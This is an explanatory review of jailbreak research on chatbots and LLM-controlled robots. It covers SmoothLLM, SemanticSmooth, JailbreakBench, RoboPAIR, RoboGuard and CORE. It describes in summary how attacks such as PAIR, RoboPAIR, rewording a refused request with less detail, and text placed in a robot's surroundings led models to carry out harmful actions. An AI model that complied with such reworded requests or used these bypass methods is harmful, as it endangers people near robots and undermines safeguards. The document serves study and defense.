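### Rewriting prompts instead of altering characters

Some of the same researchers, including Hassani, Robey, Pappas and Wong, later tried to keep the vote while doing less damage to the prompt. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, SemanticSmooth, which asks the model to rewrite each copy. There are seven kinds of rewriting: correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting.

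The best kind of rewriting depends on the prompt. Correcting the spelling tends to destroy a nonsense suffix but leaves a well-written jailbreak almost unchanged, while summarizing may remove the fictional story that makes such a jailbreak work. An ordinary question should change as little as possible. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose a rewriting for each prompt, rewarding it when the chatbot refused an attack or correctly answered a harmless question.

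The table gives results for Vicuna, in percent. "Transferred" attacks were made for the undefended model, and "adaptive" attacks were run against the defended model. AlpacaEval measures how often another model rates Vicuna's answers above baseline answers.

| Test | No defense | SmoothLLM (swaps) | SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success, transferred | 97.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| PAIR success, transferred | 93.7 | 50.0 | 22.0 |
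| PAIR success, adaptive | 74.7 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AlpacaEval score | 86.9 | 58.7 | 84.4 |
| PIQA score | 68.4 | 25.6 | 67.4 |

SemanticSmooth kept almost all of the nominal performance and stopped many more PAIR attacks than SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM looks much worse here than in its own paper. Its PIQA score is far below the 50 percent expected from guessing on a two-option test, which suggests that many answers matched neither option.

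SemanticSmooth stopped about three quarters of the transferred PAIR attacks that worked on an undefended model, but it cut the success rate of adaptive PAIR attacks by only about half. A rival defense, which checks a prompt with parts of it erased, held the adaptive success rate to 28.7 percent, but it scored only 28.6 on PIQA. Ji and colleagues give no certificate for SemanticSmooth. One can calculate how often random swaps will hit a suffix, but there is no comparable formula for how often a paraphrase will make an argument fail.

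Researchers outside the group have also looked for gentler ways to alter the prompt. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024) add noise to the numerical vectors that represent the prompt inside the model and combine the results as the model generates each token. They report a better balance between robustness and usefulness than SmoothLLM's. Unlike SmoothLLM, their method needs access to the inside of the model, so it doesn't work for outsiders who can only query the model.

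### JailbreakBench and the problem of measurement

Chao, Debenedetti and ten colleagues, including Hassani, tried to standardize comparisons like these in *JailbreakBench* (2024). They found that researchers had no common definition of a successful jailbreak and calculated success rates and costs in incompatible ways. Many also kept their attack prompts private or tested commercial models that changed over time, so others could not reproduce the results.

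The benchmark has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, 55 of them new. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with one to describe businesses that have misused donations. A defense that refuses anything containing suspicious words will do badly on the harmless requests.

To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, added 100 harmless examples, and compared six automated judges with the experts' majority view. A keyword judge agreed with the majority only 56 percent of the time. It labeled 64.2 percent of the harmless responses as jailbreaks and missed 9.1 percent of the real ones. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content, wrongly flagged only 9.0 percent of the harmless responses but missed 60.9 percent of the jailbreaks. They chose Llama 3 70B,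 a general-purpose model with a custom prompt, which agreed with the majority 90.7 percent of the time. The experts agreed with one another about 95 percent of the time.

If an attack actually succeeds on 50 of 100 requests, then with errors of this size the keyword judge would give a success rate of about 78 percent and Llama Guard would give about 24 percent.

SmoothLLM's main GCG tests used a keyword judge. Such a judge mostly errs by counting harmless answers as jailbreaks, so the attack success rates below 1 percent probably omit few real jailbreaks. Robey and colleagues noticed that measured attack success sometimes rose with few copies and heavy alterations, because the model replied that the question made no sense and the judge counted that reply as a jailbreak.

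JailbreakBench also stores the prompts and responses from each attack, along with the settings and the number of queries, and ranks attacks and defenses on a public leaderboard. Anyone can rerun a stored attack on a new defense, but Chao and colleagues warn that the result is only a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could achieve. They standardized how to test defenses but let researchers design their own attacks, because an adaptive attack has to be tailored to the defense.

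Two later papers that Hassani co-wrote show further limits of such scores. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) treats jailbreaking as a reasoning problem to which an attacker can apply varying amounts of computing power, so a low attack success rate means little unless we know how much the testers used. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) deals with misuse spread over many requests that each look harmless. A test that scores one prompt at a time will miss this kind of misuse.

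Hassani, Karbasi and Robey gave a tutorial, *Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems*, at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. In the abstract, they write that work on attacks and defenses has generally made models safer, citing the robustness of OpenAI's o-series and Anthropic's Claude 3 models, but that reaching acceptable standards of safety "remains a work in progress". Developers have since replaced those models with much more capable ones, so their test results are not evidence about the safeguards of current systems, which need their own adaptive tests. Jailbreaks have also become more dangerous, because a model that controls software or a robot can act on a harmful request instead of only answering it. Hassani, Karbasi and Robey write that, in the worst case, future attacks may try to make models replicate themselves or seek power.

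## Why are robots harder to protect than chatbots, and what does Hassani propose?

A chatbot can refuse to give bomb-making instructions no matter who asks. That kind of blanket rule doesn't work for a robot command like "walk forward two meters", which is harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous if someone is lying on the floor. A safeguard that checks only the request can't distinguish the two cases. Hassani and his colleagues therefore argue for context-aware safety, which means judging an action by the situation where the robot would carry it out.

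They came to this view by attacking robots. In Choi's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* (2024), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hassani said jailbreaking a robot could be "far more alarming" than jailbreaking a chatbot.

### RoboPAIR

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested three systems. Dolphins, a self-driving model from NVIDIA, takes a short video and writes a driving plan. The Jackal is a wheeled research robot that used GPT-4o for planning. The Unitree Go2 is a commercial robot dog that passes spoken commands to GPT-3.5. The team tried seven harmful tasks on each system, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, five times each. Their attack, RoboPAIR, adapts the chatbot attack PAIR so that the attacking model looks for commands the robot can carry out rather than for harmful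 text.

The table shows how many of the 35 trials succeeded.

| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Same request with less detail, after a refusal | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The perfect scores come from 35 trials of only seven tasks, and repeated trials of one task tend to end the same way. For example, all five direct requests that worked on Dolphins were for running a stop sign. The effective sample is closer to seven than to 35. If the seven tasks were a random sample of harmful tasks, seven successes would show with 95 percent confidence only that RoboPAIR works on at least 65 percent of such tasks. Even that bound may not apply, because the team chose the tasks by hand.

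The Dolphins trials counted a dangerous written plan as a successful attack, even though no car moved, whereas the Go2 had to perform the action. Attacking the Go2 or the Jackal required physical access to the robot. All the language models involved are now old, so these success rates are weak evidence of how easily robots running current models could be attacked.

The simple rewording is more revealing than RoboPAIR itself. After refusing a harmful request, the robots nearly always complied when the tester asked again with fewer details, even though the refused request was still in the model's context. Robey and colleagues conclude that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". A person who leaves out the purpose after a refusal is arguably an adversary, even if doing so takes little skill. Still, the refusals evidently depended on how the tester described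 the harm rather than on the movements themselves.

Before publication, the team sent a draft to the three manufacturers and to leading AI companies. According to *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots* (Wojcik, 2024), Penn was also working with the manufacturers to improve their safety testing.

### What text filters miss

Independent work from October 2026 suggests that the problem persists in newer systems. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into motion. The models they tested output only actions, so they cannot refuse. In a simulated kitchen, Karne and Balaji requested ordinary tasks, such as turning on a stove, and gave either a harmless or a harmful reason for each. They stated some of the harmful reasons more bluntly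 than others.

One model, π0.5, completed 95 to 97 percent of the tasks, whatever the reason for the request. Three text filters built for chatbots flagged 92 to 98 percent of the explicitly harmful requests. When the harm was only implied, no filter flagged more than 6 percent, though human annotators recognized the intent in 82 percent. With the two weaker filters, 95 percent of the implied-harm runs ended with the task completed and no warning.

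Recalibrating the filters on robot instructions helped, but most filters had to flag about 10 percent of harmless instructions to stop more than half of the implied-harm runs.

The other model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed no harmful requests, but this doesn't show that it is safe. It also failed every harmless request that came with a reason, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence. The experiment covers only five tasks in one kitchen, but Karne and Balaji cite a similar result from HazardArena, another 2026 benchmark, in which models carried out safe and unsafe versions of the same movement.

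### RoboGuard

RoboGuard, from Ravichandran and colleagues' *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), is the Penn group's first defense built for robots. It checks a robot's plan against the robot's surroundings before any part of the plan runs. Hassani is the last of the paper's five authors.

Suppose an operator wants a robot never to block an exit. The operator writes that rule once, in ordinary language, along with a description of what the robot can do. As the robot works, it keeps a map in the form of a graph of places and objects. A separate language model reads the rules and the map, and reasons in writing about how the rules apply. If the map shows that doorway 2 is the way out of an office, the model might produce the constraint

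**G ¬ stop(doorway 2)**

This is temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never stop in doorway 2.

Suppose a jailbreak makes the robot's planner propose driving to doorway 2 and waiting there. A program compares the plan with the constraint and finds a violation, so the robot does not run it. A plan to drive through the doorway and inspect the corridor would pass.

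The model that writes the constraints never receives the user's messages, so a user cannot prompt it to drop a rule. The abstract describes the last step as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but the algorithm in the 2025 preprint accepts a plan only if the whole plan satisfies the constraints, and otherwise falls back on the safety constraints alone. If one step of a ten-step plan were forbidden, the algorithm would discard the nine harmless steps too.

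Under jailbreaking attacks, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92.3 to 2.3 percent. Under adaptive attacks, which take the defense into account, the share was between 2.5 and 5.2 percent. These are strong results, although the defenders again designed the adaptive attacks themselves. The abstract of the 2026 journal version by Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues gives the share as "below 3%", compared with below 2.5 percent in the preprint, and reports no loss of performance on safe plans.

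RoboGuard's logical guarantee is that every plan the robot follows will satisfy the constraints the model wrote, even if the plan comes from a new jailbreak. The defender can test RoboGuard's model and map before the robot starts work, whereas SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how fragile the attacker's text is, which a defender cannot know in advance.

But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the constraints are right. If the model specifies doorway 3 by mistake, or the map omits doorway 2, the program will verify the plan correctly and the robot will still block the exit. The measured rates are therefore the only evidence about the whole system.

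Because the shielded model does not read the user's message, it can also miss a harmful motive. In one of Karne and Balaji's examples, the user asks a robot to put cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. A map would show the cheese and the bowl, but the harmful purpose appears only in the message. RoboGuard is therefore better suited to catching plans that are dangerous because of where the robot is than ordinary acts with a bad motive.

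### CORE

RoboGuard needs a map that already includes the relevant objects. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), which Hassani also coauthored, presents CORE. This system works from camera images in places the robot has never seen.

A vision-language model identifies safe and unsafe regions in an image using four spatial terms: on, near, around and between. For a row of traffic cones, it might label the space between the cones unsafe, even though a robot could physically drive through. Another program finds the cones in the image and marks that space. A depth camera then helps place the marked points on a floor grid with squares 20 centimeters wide. A square with 8 safe points and 12 unsafe ones has an estimated 40 percent probability of being safe, which is below the 50 percent threshold, so the square is off limits.

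The controller uses a control barrier function, h, which here is the distance to the edge of the safe area. It picks the motion closest to the planned one that satisfies

**rate of change of h ≥ −0.25 · h**

A robot heading straight for the edge from 2 meters away may move at no more than 0.5 meters per second. The limit falls to 0.1 meters per second at 0.4 meters and to zero at the edge, so the robot does not cross it. This works only if the robot recognizes a hazard before entering it. The vision-language model takes about four seconds per image, during which a robot moving at 0.5 meters per second travels 2 meters. Some of CORE's failures in simulation happened because the correct constraint arrived too late.

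Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 runs, going to the destination would have taken the robot somewhere unsafe, and CORE succeeded if it prevented that. In the other half, the planned route was safe, and CORE succeeded if it let the robot finish the route.

| Method | Safe routes completed | Unsafe routes prevented |
|---|---|---|
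| Correct rules given in advance | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Rules written by a language model before the run | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The comparison with rules written beforehand is the most useful because it isolates the benefit of looking at the scene. A model that had not seen the site could write only generic rules, such as avoiding hazard signs. In a laboratory test on a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 safe runs and 13 of 15 unsafe ones.

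CORE also has a probabilistic guarantee for hazards that the robot fails to notice. The guarantee starts with a detection function, which gives the probability of recognizing an unsafe region from a given distance. A slower robot gets more looks at the ground ahead before reaching it. If each look had an independent 60 percent chance of revealing a hazard, the robot would miss it on all of three looks only 6.4 percent of the time.

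In practice the looks are not independent, since a sign that is hard to recognize in one image is usually hard to recognize in the next. Ravichandran and colleagues assume cautious detection rates to allow for this. They also set aside a third of the permitted risk for environments where the detection function is wrong. They calculate that if the robot starts with 4 meters of safe ground around it, at least 90 percent of trajectories will stay out of unsafe regions.

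That figure is only as reliable as the detection function. The team calibrated the function with the vision-language model's results on 100 images from their own experimental setup, where the model identified unsafe regions correctly 85 percent of the time. Those results do not measure errors in working out where a region lies on the floor, which caused most of the real robot's failures. The 28 successes in 30 simulation runs, which the team presents as confirming the guarantee, are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent.

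No failure in either set of tests came from the controller crossing a correctly placed boundary. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* and argue that even a reliable controller cannot protect against a danger its rules leave out. Their example is a robot that moves a lamp whose cord has caught on a glass pitcher. The arm stays clear of the pitcher, as the rule requires, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table.

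CORE's tests used badly chosen destinations, and a deliberate attack through the camera could be harder to resist. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes how attackers can take over a robot's decisions by placing text in its surroundings, without hacking its software.

### "Beyond alignment" and other positions

Hassani and eight coauthors made the general case for context-aware safety in *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Robotics* in April 2026. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), they argue that alignment has taught chatbots to refuse requests that are harmful everywhere, but a robot must recognize when a reasonable request becomes dangerous. For instance, a robot can safely pour hot water into a mug but not onto a hand.

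They recommend giving the robot's model explicit written rules, checking its behavior at several stages, and training it on data that show when an action is safe or unsafe. Hassani said that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end" and has to extend across the whole system. RoboGuard and CORE provide such checks, but neither trains the robot's own model to behave more safely.

Combining checks helps only if they fail in different cases. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of dangers will together miss 1 percent if their errors are independent, and 10 percent if they miss the same ones. In Karne and Balaji's results, one filter caught 6 percent of the implied-harm requests and the other two caught almost none, so running all three together would still have missed about 94 percent. A check that examines the scene or the motion is more likely to catch what these filters miss than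 another filter applied to the same sentence.

Kim, Chen and colleagues put more weight on separate guardrails in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026). They accept that safety training improves a model's typical behavior, but object that it leaves nothing to stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. They want one guardrail to screen plans and another to limit physical motion, which are roughly the jobs of RoboGuard and CORE's controller. They also criticize relying only on RoboGuard's type of check, because checks on plans cannot guarantee safe motion and the language models in them can make things up.

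*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should design for safety from data collection onward. Guardrails are only the last layer in this approach, and a guardrail for a robot that can do anything would need an equally broad understanding of danger. The paper acknowledges that the approach is difficult in practice, because most robot data show experts working successfully and recording dangerous situations could put people at risk. Simulators avoid that risk but are poor at predicting events unlike those in their training data.

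Human oversight is another option. Hakki Sevil, a robotics researcher who was not involved in RoboPAIR, told Choi that it is important wherever safety is crucial. Sinha and colleagues think it can be useful for robots to ask for help when they are unsure, but warn that frequent requests can overwhelm operators and slow the robot down. A robot that is confident but wrong will also fail to ask. Penn's account of *Beyond alignment* does not include human supervision among its three measures.

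Fazl Barez of Oxford, a coauthor of that paper, goes further in his own *AI robots can go rogue* (2026). He argues that laws in the UK, the US and the EU are unprepared for such robots and that regulators should assign liability for injuries. He also wants protections that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

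Those views are Barez's, and Hassani's quoted remarks in Choi's article and Penn's account do not address regulation or existential risk. Of the robot papers, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, which Hassani wrote with four others, comes closest to taking a position on catastrophe. It says that the technology "does not pose a truly catastrophic risk *yet*". The paper's reasons are that the robots of 2024 could not carry out harmful actions without targeted prompting and that attacking two of the three systems required physical access.
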